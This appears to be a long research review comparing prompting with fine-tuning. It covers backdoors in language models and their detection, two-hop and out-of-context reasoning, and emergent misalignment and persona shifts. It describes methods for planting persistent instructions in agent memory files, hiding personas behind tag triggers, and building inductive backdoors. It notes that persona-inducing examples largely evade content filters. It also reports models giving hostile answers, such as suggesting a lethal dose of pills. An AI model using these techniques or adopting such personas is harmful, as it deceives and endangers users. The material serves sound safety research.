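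Backdoors can differ in behavior by missing the trigger, firing without it, or responding differently to inputs that resemble it. How visible the rule is and whether it survives depend on whether it is stored in text or in weights.

A prompted rule is visible only to people who can read the prompt, and the people at risk may not be among them. Zhang and colleagues consider customized chatbots whose makers keep the plain-language instructions secret from the businesses that use them. Wei and colleagues consider a plain-language rule hidden in a model's configuration, where the company that deploys the model does not see it.

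Text can also outlast a single conversation. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) studies attacks on AI agents that keep memory and skill files and reread them later. Once a planted instruction was in one of these files, it took effect in 28.6% to 94.3% of tests with Qwen3.5-Plus, depending on the attack and the type of file. In one set of memory tests, 60.7% of the planted instructions worked in the same session, and another 33.6% worked when the researchers tried them in a new one. These instructions persisted without any change to the model's weights, but deleting the file would remove them.

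A trained rule is harder to remove. Haselhorst and colleagues, citing Hubinger and colleagues, report that backdoors can survive further supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the unwanted behavior. Adversarial training can even leave the trigger better hidden. Masiak and colleagues had more success by switching off the parts of the trained add-on that carried the backdoor, which stopped the hateful reply on at least 99.9% of triggered prompts. When the add-on covered several layers and used their sparse design, the models also kept their ability to follow instructions. However, the researchers needed to know the trigger to find the right parts.

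Later training can change how a model responds to a sentence in its system prompt, though it cannot delete the sentence. Judging by the results for stronger models, training that makes a model better at following instructions would probably make a prompted trigger more reliable. Training a model to ignore suspicious instructions could make the trigger less reliable.

### Imitating a backdoor and finding one

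People often confuse two questions about prompts and backdoors. The first is whether some prompt can make a clean model act like a backdoored one. The second is whether anyone other than the person who trained a backdoor into a model can find an input that sets it off.

Finding a backdoor's trigger can be very hard even when the behavior is simple. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token triggers, and testing them all at a million per second would take nearly four years. But someone who already knows the trigger can type it, or write a prompt that describes the rule to a clean model. So the difficulty of the search is not evidence that prompts cannot imitate backdoors.

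Auditors who have the weights can narrow their guesses. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtracted a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights, found the directions in which the change had the strongest effect, and translated these directions into words. For the whale backdoor, their best method ranked a whale-related word first. In 11 of 12 settings, it ranked a word that named the hidden behavior in its top ten. An auditor would still have to work out which word mattered.

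Another of their methods searches for the trigger itself. It ranked the trigger first or second when the hidden behavior did not dominate the training data, but it ranked the trigger just as high in control models that had seen the trigger and had no backdoor. An auditor would therefore have to try each candidate on the model to see whether it changed the behavior. Every method they tested failed on at least one backdoor or attempt at evasion.

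In experiments by Haselhorst and colleagues, prompts related to the trigger also produced unusual activations. This gives auditors another way to find the trigger, since they could start from the most unusual prompts in a broad collection and work toward it. Haselhorst and colleagues also describe a 2026 scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues that recovers triggers by getting the model to leak memorized training examples. The scanner depends on memorization, but Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of it in a backdoor they had trained themselves.

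In the worst case, cryptographic constructions can make finding a backdoor's trigger computationally infeasible.

The two questions overlap in one situation, when someone has the backdoored model but does not know its rule and wants to write a prompt that makes the clean model behave the same way. They would first have to discover the trigger, so a suitable one-sentence prompt might exist but be impractical to find.

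### A matched experiment

Researchers would need to compare three versions of the same original model to settle whether a prompt can do what training does here. A prompted version would have the trigger rule in its system prompt. A trained version would learn from answers that the experimenters wrote to fit the rule. A distilled version would learn from the prompted version's answers, without the system prompt. The behavior should be harmless, such as mentioning whales, so that refusals do not affect the result.

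A fair test would put as much care into the prompt as into the training. Wei and colleagues improved their loss function after the standard one gave poor results, so the test should also try many wordings of the rule, choose the one that works best on the training examples, and then evaluate it on new inputs. Otherwise a hit rate like Phi-4's 36.5% might reflect the choice of prompt more than the limits of prompting in general.

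The test inputs would include pairs that differ only in the trigger, a range of near misses and many ordinary requests. A few hundred ordinary requests would be too few. If one version misfires 0.1% of the time and another 0.5%, the expected counts in 1,000 requests are 1 and 5, a difference that could easily be chance. In 5,000 requests they are 5 and 25, which probably would not be. The researchers should also compare the quality of the ordinary answers. Wang and colleagues show two models that both had hit rates of about 71%, but one answered normal questions well and the other kept repeating itself.

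Even two training runs on the same data give slightly different models, so it would be unreasonable to expect a prompted model to match a trained one exactly. The researchers could train several copies with different random seeds and measure how often they disagree. If the prompted model disagreed with the trained copies no more often than they disagreed among themselves, including on near misses, the prompt would have installed the backdoor for practical purposes.

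If a gap remained but shrank as models improved, that would point to trouble following instructions, while a gap that persisted in the strongest models would be better evidence of a limit on prompting. If the distilled version behaved like the prompted version while the trained version did not, the gap would come from the answers used for training and not from storing the rule in the weights.

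## Whether a prompt can replace facts learned in training

Out-of-context reasoning may be harder to replace with a prompt than a backdoor is, because the model may have learned something that no single training document states.

Researchers use "out-of-context reasoning" for three abilities. A model may act on a description, such as answering in German because it learned in training that Pangolin does. It may combine two facts, such as who makes Pangolin and what language Pangolin speaks, without writing out any steps. Or it may infer a hidden fact from thousands of documents that each contain only a little evidence.

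### Acting on a description

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, then had it answer 100 questions as each one. When the data repeated one sentence about each chatbot 300 times, the model did the right task on at most 6% of questions, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. With 300 paraphrases instead, accuracy rose to 17%. When the question named only the chatbot's company, so the model had to combine two facts, the best score was 9%.

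Some of these errors had little to do with out-of-context reasoning. One chatbot had to reply with a country's calling code, which the model might not know. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, but they were worse at acting on them. Smaller models also did worse when the description was in the prompt, so a prompt would not have fixed every failure.

Facts learned in training could still affect what a model learned later. Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a small model for positive film reviews, with a reward ten times as large for replying in German. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. A model that had learned about Pangolin soon replied in German 88% of the time, while a model trained without the Pangolin documents never discovered the larger reward. A sentence about Pangolin in the prompt would probably have helped the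 second model too, but Berglund and colleagues did not test this.

### Chaining two facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested chaining more strictly. They invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned four models on them, including GPT-4o. For 450 pairs, the training data also contained a question that combined the two facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born. For the other 243, the models had to combine the facts themselves.

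The models recalled the separate facts and did well on the combined questions if they could write out the steps. If they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

Models could answer the same kind of question when both facts appeared in one training document. A model without this fine-tuning could also answer it when the facts were in its prompt, among ten unrelated pairs. In a third variant, Llama 3 8B learned an invented fact, such as a fictional person's favorite programming language, and had to combine it with a real one, such as who created that language. It answered about 20% of these questions correctly. It recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, so it would have scored roughly 64% if it had always combined the facts it recalled.

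Balesni and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from the name linking the two facts. In training, "Hay" is the answer to one question and the subject of another. The internal state that makes a model say "Hay" may not let it look up where Hay was born. A model that writes the name down can then read it as an ordinary word.

Experiments on small transformers support this explanation. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on single facts and some two-step questions. The models could answer a new two-step question if its second fact had been the second step of another question in training. If they had seen that fact only by itself, they failed no matter how long they trained. The lower layers correctly identified the linking entity, but the upper layers had not learned to look up the second fact. When the model learned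 single facts, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only had to turn it into a word. Results improved greatly when the researchers redesigned the model to pass its output through the same layers a second time.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that such designs do not always help. They trained transformers to predict every token, as language models do, and tested them on questions whose linking entity had not appeared in any two-step training example. A standard transformer and an existing looped design both answered almost none correctly. A new design, which passes the linking entity back as if it were an input word, did better at first, but its accuracy fell with further training even though it retained both facts.

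Large pretrained models have nevertheless become much better at chaining facts. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle with this. One proposed test was to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death without writing any steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

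Greenblatt also built a larger set of questions, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. A model that always guessed the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. The Gemini scores are slightly uncertain because users cannot turn off Gemini's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of each Gemini reply and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning may have stayed hidden. More recently, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) found GPT-6 Astra much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at such questions.

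Gemini's scores in the table depend partly on the prompt. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which raised Gemini's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. The numbers give the model more tokens to compute over before it answers, but no useful information. A prompt can therefore improve how a model uses facts in its weights without supplying any facts.

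These questions use facts that the models learned in pretraining, often from many documents. They do not test whether a current model could chain two facts that it learned separately in fine-tuning, a task at which Balesni and colleagues found that models failed completely.

A strong model can easily chain facts that are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table of possible answers for each step. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered every two-step and three-step question correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones. Weaker models may fail even with the facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on a two-step question about birth years. The prompt stated all the facts in a few short sentences. The best models scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing,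 and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

### Inferring a city from distances

A model that chains facts starts from stated facts. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn a fact that none of its training documents stated. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between real cities and a place called City 50337. One document might put it 2,300 km from Istanbul, another 9,000 km from Seoul and a third 10,200 km from Lima. Each distance places City 50337 on a circle around a known city, and the circles meet near Paris.

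None of the known cities was within 2,000 km of Paris, and the researchers added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances. The training data had about 5,000 documents for each of five hidden cities. The model then had to name each hidden city without any of these documents in its prompt and without writing out its reasoning. It gave the right name 56% of the time on average.

The model could also use what it had inferred. When asked to choose a common food in City 50337 from five dishes, four of them from nearby countries, it gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. This requires combining the inferred location with knowledge from pretraining, which sometimes worked for Balesni and colleagues.

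The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Treutlein and colleagues chose famous cities because the model strongly favored well-known places. When the right answer was Ankara, it tended to say Istanbul, even if the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. The 56% therefore depends on the evidence and the model's pretrained expectations favoring the same answer.

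In another task, the researchers gave 19 simple functions random six-letter names. Each training document showed the result of applying a function to a number, such as 19 giving 6 for the function that divides by three and rounds down. They then tested whether the model knew what each function did:

| Test | Trained model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Write the function as code | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Choose the right description | 0.74 | 0.20 |
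| Find an input that gives a stated output | 0.60 | 0.11 |

The figures are average probabilities of a correct answer. The baselines account for answers the model would tend to give anyway. For writing code, for example, the baseline is the probability that the model gives the same definition when the question names a different function.

Once a model has identified a simple function, it can work backward from an output to an input using what it learned about inverses in pretraining, so this ability doesn't necessarily conflict with the reversal curse.

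Results varied a lot between functions. The model wrote the right code for x − 1 about 65% of the time but almost never for x + 5, for which it often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. It did well on x + 883 in a separate experiment, so large or unusual constants don't explain the failures.

The other three tasks were to learn the bias of a coin from single flips, the values of hidden variables from whether their sums were odd or even, and which two functions had produced a set of numbers. The last was the hardest because the data gave the model no name to attach the hidden information to, but the model still scored above the baseline. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

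### The same documents in a prompt

Treutlein and colleagues also put training documents in the prompt of the original GPT-3.5 and asked it the same questions. Its average score was lower than the fine-tuned model's on all five tasks. It beat the baselines on the two function tasks but essentially failed on cities, coins and hidden variables.

This is the most direct evidence that models infer hidden facts better through training, but the comparison was limited. The prompt contained at most 200 documents, while fine-tuning used up to 32,000 that were relevant to a question. The prompted model could not write out any reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues chose the tasks to demonstrate learning from training data and did not try to improve the prompts. They say they do not expect fine-tuning to outperform prompting in general.

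They doubt that the number of documents explains the result, because going from 10 to 200 made little or no difference. The coin task supports this doubt, because a prompt with 200 flips of the right coin contains enough evidence. They calculate that an ideal observer who sees 122 flips can tell with 90% reliability whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, and that 200 flips raise the reliability to 95%.

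The ban on written reasoning seems a better explanation. A model allowed to write out its reasoning could count the heads and divide by the number of flips. It could find the hidden variables with simple algebra (if X1 + X2 is odd and X2 is 0, then X1 must be 1). It could identify City 50337 by checking a few candidate cities against the distances. Without writing, it has to do this work in a single pass over the prompt. Fine-tuning spreads the work over many small updates, each of which slightly improves the model's predictions.

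A better model might also do more with the same prompt. Early tests with GPT-4 gave better in-context results on every task. An appendix to *Connecting the Dots* reports that GPT-4o improved on GPT-3.5 at naming the cities from documents in its prompt, but did worse than fine-tuning. Even with GPT-3.5, prompting did better than fine-tuning on some tests, including applying one hidden function after another.

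No published study appears to have repeated the comparison with long prompts and written reasoning. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, 2026) has a similar title but tests how well models fill in missing sentences in stories.

*CL-bench* (2026) comes closer, since some of its tasks ask models to discover a law from data in the prompt. Models solved about 6% fewer of these tasks than of those that only require applying stated rules. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, and GPT-5.2 only 22.2%. So inferring rules from a prompt was still hard for models released in late 2025, although these problems are more complex than finding a city from distances. The benchmark does not show whether training on the same data would have worked better.

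### What training adds to the model

In some cases, a simple change to a model lets it infer a hidden fact. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, using LoRA in a single layer. They recorded the vector that LoRA added to the activations at each of 20 tokens in a training example and 20 tokens in an unrelated text. Nearly all of these vectors lay along the same line, so LoRA was in effect adding a steering vector, though its size could vary with the text.

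The researchers then trained steering vectors directly, without LoRA. For the city and function tasks, they added the vector only where the invented name appeared, and this worked at least as well as LoRA.

This may explain why training on distances also teaches a model about food. Gemma already has some internal representation of Tokyo, which it uses for questions about geography, food and language. If training shifts the representation of the invented name toward that of Tokyo, the model's distance predictions improve, and so do its answers to the other questions, because they depend on the same representation. The model doesn't have to infer during training that the city must be Tokyo.

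The trained vectors did not resemble the difference between the model's activations for the real name and for the invented one, and repeated training runs produced quite different vectors. When Wang and colleagues applied LoRA to every layer, Gemma almost completely failed to identify the cities and functions. They suggest that the single-layer version worked because it was less prone to overfitting. The steering-vector account may therefore not describe what happened in GPT-3.5, because OpenAI has not published its fine-tuning method.

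Where the account holds, training does something close to redefining a word, and the sentence "City 50337 is Paris" does that too.

### Models that describe their own habits

Wang and colleagues also studied a task from a January 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, who had trained models to consistently choose either risky or safe options. The training data never labeled the options as risky or safe. When asked about themselves afterward, the models could describe this habit in answers such as "I am risky".

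A steering vector can produce this apparent self-knowledge in Gemma. The same vector that makes the model choose risky options also makes it describe itself as risky. For the model trained to be safe, the words closest to the vector that LoRA added included "cautious" and "lowering". A general shift toward caution would change both the model's choices and its self-description without the model needing to observe its own behavior.

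A prompt that describes the model as a risk-taker could also have both effects, but the model's self-description would then show only that it had read the prompt. To test whether a model can recognize a habit from evidence in its context, researchers would have to show it examples of its choices without describing them.

Betley and colleagues also trained models to take risks only when a trigger was present, and found that the models could report having a backdoor. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce this in Gemma. With either LoRA or steering vectors, Gemma followed the trigger almost perfectly on new examples of the training task, but was worse than the original model at reporting the backdoor. Models' awareness of their own backdoors is therefore less well established than their awareness of habits that don't depend on a trigger.

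It is also odd that a steering vector can produce a backdoor at all, since Wang and colleagues added the same vector to the last token whether or not the trigger was present. Attention offers a possible explanation. The score that the last token gives to an earlier token j is roughly q·k_j, where q is a vector computed from the last token and k_j is one computed from token j. If the steering vector changes q by a fixed amount d, the score becomes

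(q + d)·k_j = q·k_j + d·k_j

The change d is the same every time, but d·k_j depends on which tokens are in the text. If d points in a similar direction to the trigger's k_j, the last token attends more to the trigger when it is present, and little changes when it is absent. To check this, Wang and colleagues restored the original q at the last token in every layer, and the backdoor stopped working. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

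### True and false inferences

Training can also lead a model to infer things that do not follow from its data. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that the same process produces both these inferences and reasonable ones. Suppose a model learns that several people live in Paris and speak French, and that Raul lives in Paris. It may infer that Raul speaks French, which is reasonable. If it instead learns that those people code in Java, it may infer just as readily that Raul does too.

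They tested five open models with seven to nine billion parameters on five sets of associations. In each set, the data gave one fact about every person but the matching second fact for only a fifth of them. The models then ranked ten possible answers for everyone else, with 0 as the best rank. The correct answer's rank would average 4.5 if the ranking were random, and about 2 if a model had learned only which five answers were of the right type.

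| Model | Real city–language pairs | False city–language pairs | Sport–music pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.63 |

Every model did best when the associations agreed with what it already knew. Most also extended arbitrary associations to new people, though not in every case. Qwen did no better than chance when the data paired cities with the wrong languages, probably because its existing knowledge favored the correct languages.

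Huang and colleagues trace the effect to a preference in how gradient descent finds solutions. In a one-layer transformer with separate output and value matrices, training favors a product of the two with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Matrices with a small nuclear norm tend to have a few strong patterns that repeat across rows. A simplified example has one row for each person and one column for each fact:

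| | Lives in Paris | Codes in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | ? |

If the missing entry is 0, the nuclear norm is about 2.24. If it is 1, the two rows are identical and the norm is 2, the lowest possible value. A preference for a small nuclear norm therefore fills in 1, which means that Raul codes in Java. A preference for a small sum of squared entries would fill in 0 instead. In the experiments, the same transformer could not make such inferences when a single matrix replaced the two separate ones.

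The preference depends only on patterns in the data, whether they reflect a real connection or a coincidence. Someone writing a prompt to replace the training would usually want to leave out conclusions based on coincidences.

### Supplying the conclusion or the evidence

A developer could replace the training on City 50337 with one sentence in the prompt, "City 50337 is Paris." Treutlein and colleagues did not test this, but the original GPT-3.5 should then choose a French dish far more reliably than the trained model did, because they had kept only dishes that the original model could match to the right country. The developer could also state a function's definition or a coin's bias in the prompt.

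Models trained on flips of a coin that landed heads 80% of the time predicted heads with a probability above 90%, so a prompt meant to match them would have to state the higher figure. The trained model can sometimes supply the sentence for the prompt, since it can often name the hidden city or write out the function. Getting a prompt this way is harder when the model cannot describe the hidden information well, as in the task with two unnamed functions.

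A prompt that states the conclusion gets the right answers from a model, but someone else has made the inference for it. The claim that out-of-context reasoning needs weight updates is true by definition if it means that the information must come from training, and almost certainly false for these tasks if it means that only training can produce the right answers. It is worth testing only if it means that a model can't draw the same conclusion from evidence in its prompt as it does from training on that evidence.

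To test this, researchers could fine-tune a current model on the 5,045 documents about City 50337 and give the original model the same documents in its prompt. At about 40 tokens each, the documents would take up roughly 200,000 tokens, which fits in the longest contexts now available. The prompted model would answer once immediately and once after writing out its reasoning. A third version would see only the sentence that names the city, to show how well the model can answer when it does not have to infer which city it is. The hidden cities should include obscure ones, so that guessing a famous city does not help.

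If the prompted model succeeded only when it could write out its reasoning, the limit would be how much it can infer in a single pass, and a prompt could get around that by asking it to reason in writing. If the fine-tuned model still did better after the prompted model had reasoned at length about the same documents, that would be much stronger evidence that some inferences require training.

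## Whether examples in a prompt can change a model's character

A model trained on distances between cities can infer which city an invented name stands for. A model can also infer from example answers what kind of character, or persona, would give them, and then adopt that persona on unrelated questions. In 2025, the researchers who discovered the most alarming case reported producing it by training but not with examples in a prompt. Later experiments produced it with examples too, though some related changes of persona still seem to need training.

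### Training on insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without telling the user it was insecure. When they asked such a model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No". They then tested it on neutral, open-ended questions. It gave misaligned answers, meaning hostile or harmful ones, 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. It suggested that humans should be enslaved, and when a user wrote "hey, I feel bored", it recommended a potentially lethal dose of sleeping pills. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

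Training on a control dataset, in which the replies were the same but the users had asked for insecure code, did not cause broad misalignment, so the flawed code alone does not explain the effect. A plausible explanation is that a helpful assistant would write insecure code for someone who asked for it, but only a careless or malicious character would slip it into the program of someone who hadn't. Training on the original data would therefore make a malicious persona more likely, and the model would also adopt that persona when answering unrelated questions, such as those about boredom.

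An experiment on base models, which have had no training as assistants, fits this explanation. After training on insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers 58.2% of the time when the chat format labeled their turns "Assistant", but only 5.6% of the time when it labeled them "User_2". The difference may partly reflect how closely each label matched the training format.

The malicious persona also seems to exist before the training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This shows that the original weights can produce broad misalignment, but not that a prompt could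 make them do so, because the researchers changed the activations directly.

### Harmful examples in a prompt

In their 2025 conference slides, Betley and colleagues wrote that they were "unable to reproduce EM using in-context learning". A failed search for a prompt is only weak evidence that no prompt would work.

In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) found examples that did change a model's character. They put 16 examples of narrow bad behavior in the prompts of models from four families, then asked unrelated questions. The models gave misaligned answers 1% to 24% of the time. The top of this range is similar to the 20% for the trained GPT-4o, but *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) cites about 50% for GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code. The models and data differ, so we can't tell from these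 figures which method is stronger.

Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between a model's safety training and its tendency to continue the pattern in its context. To test this, they told the models to prioritize either safety or the context. Misaligned answers became rarer with the first instruction and more common with the second. This fits their explanation, but an instruction to be safe would probably reduce harmful answers whatever caused them.

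### Broad changes from harmless data

The examples that cause emergent misalignment are themselves harmful. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed that harmless training data can also change a model's persona. They call this weird generalization.

GPT-4.1 began to act as though it came from the 19th century after training on only 208 examples in which a user asked for a bird species and the reply was an outdated name from that century. It said that the United States had 38 states, which was true in the early 1880s, and called the electrical telegraph a major recent invention. Training on the old German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia made the model act as though it were in Germany between the 1920s and 1940s. Training it to name only Israeli foods when asked for a dish made it give partisan pro-Israel answers about politics.

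Another dataset contained 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless, and none was unique to him. The model trained on them adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. The researchers could also hide the persona behind a trigger by giving the biographical examples distinctive formatting and mixing them with ordinary examples, which made up 97% of the data. The model then acted like Hitler only when the formatting was present.

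The researchers also created what they call inductive backdoors, in which neither the trigger nor the behavior it sets off appears in the training data. They trained a model on the Terminator's benevolent goals in the later films. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the original Terminator. It had evidently combined the training data with what it knew about the films.

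A second inductive backdoor used strings of digits as triggers. The fifth and sixth digits gave the number of a US president, so 57201609 was the trigger to act like the 16th, Abraham Lincoln. The researchers left some presidents out of the training data and tested whether the model could work out their triggers. It failed in some training runs. In the successful runs, accuracy on the missing presidents rose rapidly from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, with no matching jump in the training loss.

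Betley and colleagues explain the bird result with Bayes' rule:

P(persona | data) ∝ P(data | persona) × P(persona)

An ordinary modern assistant would hardly ever give 208 outdated bird names in a row, so the data are strong evidence against that persona. A general 19th-century persona and a modern assistant that uses old names only for birds fit the data equally well. Because all the examples are about birds, only the prior, P(persona), can decide between these two. Betley and colleagues suggest that the prior favors the general persona because pretraining data include many 19th-century speakers but nobody who uses 19th-century language only when naming birds.

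They acknowledge that they worked this out after seeing the results and can't predict what a new dataset will do. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) gives some independent support. It finds that a model can learn to misbehave on the training task alone if the loss penalizes changes in its behavior elsewhere. Without the penalty, training tends toward general misalignment, which reaches a lower loss on the data and better survives small disturbances to the model.

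### The same data in a prompt

If training changes the probabilities of personas the model had already learned, examples in a prompt might change them too. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026), tested this by giving Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 prompts that contained the Hitler facts as questions and answers. Each prompt ended with one of five questions about identity, such as the model's name or birthplace, or one of five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They varied the number of facts, asked each question 20 times at each number, and had another model judge the answers.

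With a few facts, Llama still identified as an assistant. With about six, it identified as Hitler half the time, and by 15 it nearly always did. This S-shaped curve fits the log-odds formula of Bigelow and colleagues. Llama's alignment score on the unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. The post also mentions scores of 20 to 30 with 32 facts, but doesn't reconcile the two figures. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74. The rate at which GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler leveled off at about 90%, and its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. Qwen3-Next 80B needed more facts than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant.

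The researchers also made the persona depend on a trigger. They put tags around the Hitler facts and mixed in an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI, such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace". The model identified as Hitler nearly 100% of the time when the test question was tagged, and stayed closer to the normal assistant when it wasn't. When the researchers moved the tags to the ordinary answers, the effect reversed. The prompt never stated the rule, so the model had to infer the trigger from examples, as it would in training. But an untagged question could still bring out some of the persona, so this trigger seems to separate the two behaviors less completely than the best trained ones do.

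Not all of the datasets worked in a prompt:

| Data | Effect of training GPT-4.1 | Effect of examples in a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about Hitler | Hitler persona, broad misalignment | The same, from about six facts in Llama |
| Terminator, told that it is 1984 | Murderous goals | 30% evil answers in Llama, 70% to 79% in GPT-4.1 |
| US presidents | Right president for unseen triggers in some runs | 40% to 60% president-related answers |
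| Old bird names | 19th-century persona | Essentially none with up to 90 examples |
| Old German city names | Persona from 1920s–1940s Germany | Essentially none with up to 90 examples |
| Israeli dishes | Pro-Israel political answers | Essentially none with up to 90 examples |

In the Terminator test, one example made 44% of GPT-4.1's answers evil when the year was 1984. When the year was 1995, both models gave evil answers only 2% to 8% of the time. One example is very little evidence, so GPT-4.1 probably recognized the film and relied on what it had learned about it in training. The president test was easier than the trained version because it measured whether answers fit a president's era, not whether the model could decode an unseen trigger.

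A later paper by Kim, Berczi and Ududec extends the main result to nine personas and thirteen models. The models adopted the persona at least half the time once the prompt contained between 3 and 10 facts. Facts about harmless figures caused almost no misalignment, while facts about harmful ones led the models to express those figures' views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. The misalignment therefore came from the particular persona, not from a long list of personal facts in the prompt. Content filters flagged only 3% of these prompts, compared with 24% to 33% of prompts that directly asked for the same persona.

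The examples do not have to be biographical. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (2025) reports that models can infer a persona from yes-or-no answers to nonsense questions in their context, though each answer carries only one bit of information. It also reports that this affects the models' answers to questions about safety.

### Undoing a trained persona with examples

If training and prompting move the same log odds, examples of normal behavior should counteract a trained persona. Berczi and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the 90 Hitler facts for five passes through the data. They then filled its prompt with answers from an ordinary AI, such as that it doesn't wear glasses because it has no physical form.

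After two epochs, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time without these counter-examples, and adding them recovered 68% of the alignment it had lost. After five epochs, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and adding the counter-examples recovered only 14%.

The log-odds model predicts a drop similar to the one from 68% to 14%, so the drop need not mean that longer training makes a persona impossible to change with a prompt. Suppose that alignment falls in proportion to how often the model identifies as Hitler. Recovering 68% of the lost alignment after two epochs then means cutting the identification rate from 71% to about 23%, which lowers the log odds by 2.1. After five epochs the rate starts at 99%, and the same reduction in log odds leaves it at 92%, a recovery of only 7%. If the true starting rate was 98%, the recovery would be 13%. The counter-examples may therefore have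 lowered the log odds as much after five epochs as after two, but from a higher starting point.

The results from the first two epochs fit the model less well, because four or eight counter-examples made the Hitler persona more common instead of less. The researchers think that the question-and-answer format, which resembled the language model's training data, initially had more effect than the content of the answers.

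Berczi and colleagues also trained a version in which the persona appeared only with tags. When the trigger was present, tagged counter-examples reduced the persona's frequency from 60% to zero, while untagged ones seemed to increase it to 72%. They infer that the model keeps separate probabilities for tagged and untagged text. This explains why untagged counter-examples failed to weaken the persona, but not why they would strengthen it. If each figure comes from 100 answers, as in their main experiment, the increase could be due to chance.

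### The role-play objection

A reader who tried to replicate the experiment on Llama got different results. When given 15 facts in a single message, the model replied that the user seemed to be piecing together someone's profile. The reader suspected that models in these experiments recognize an implied request to play a part and follow it.

Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing and that personas produced by examples are largely role-play. They said that in their early experiments, trained personas were "realized" to a larger degree. The term comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues that Claude realizes its assistant character rather than playing it. According to *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, Jack Lindsey, who studies model internals at Anthropic, questioned this by asking whether a model that writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript also realizes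 Kennedy. The essay answers that the assistant is a more accurate self-model, because an AI that believes it is an assistant will find users and programming tools where it expects them. It suggests that the two cases would differ most in how well the model predicts its own behavior.

The formal definition of reach compares only outputs, so role-play counts if the answers match. But an actor and someone who really holds the character's beliefs should answer some questions differently. A tester could ask the model to step out of character, challenge the persona's beliefs, or see whether the model uses those beliefs to solve other problems.

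In June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *personascope measuring how deeply llms adopt personas*, introduced two scores of this kind, both from 0 to 1. One measures how consistently a model identifies as the persona, including when a user asks it to drop any character. The other measures value drift, mainly by how often the model complies with harmful requests or gives misaligned answers. They gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in four ways:

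| Method | Depth of persona | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, persona tied to a tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning without a tag | 0.72 | 0.41 |
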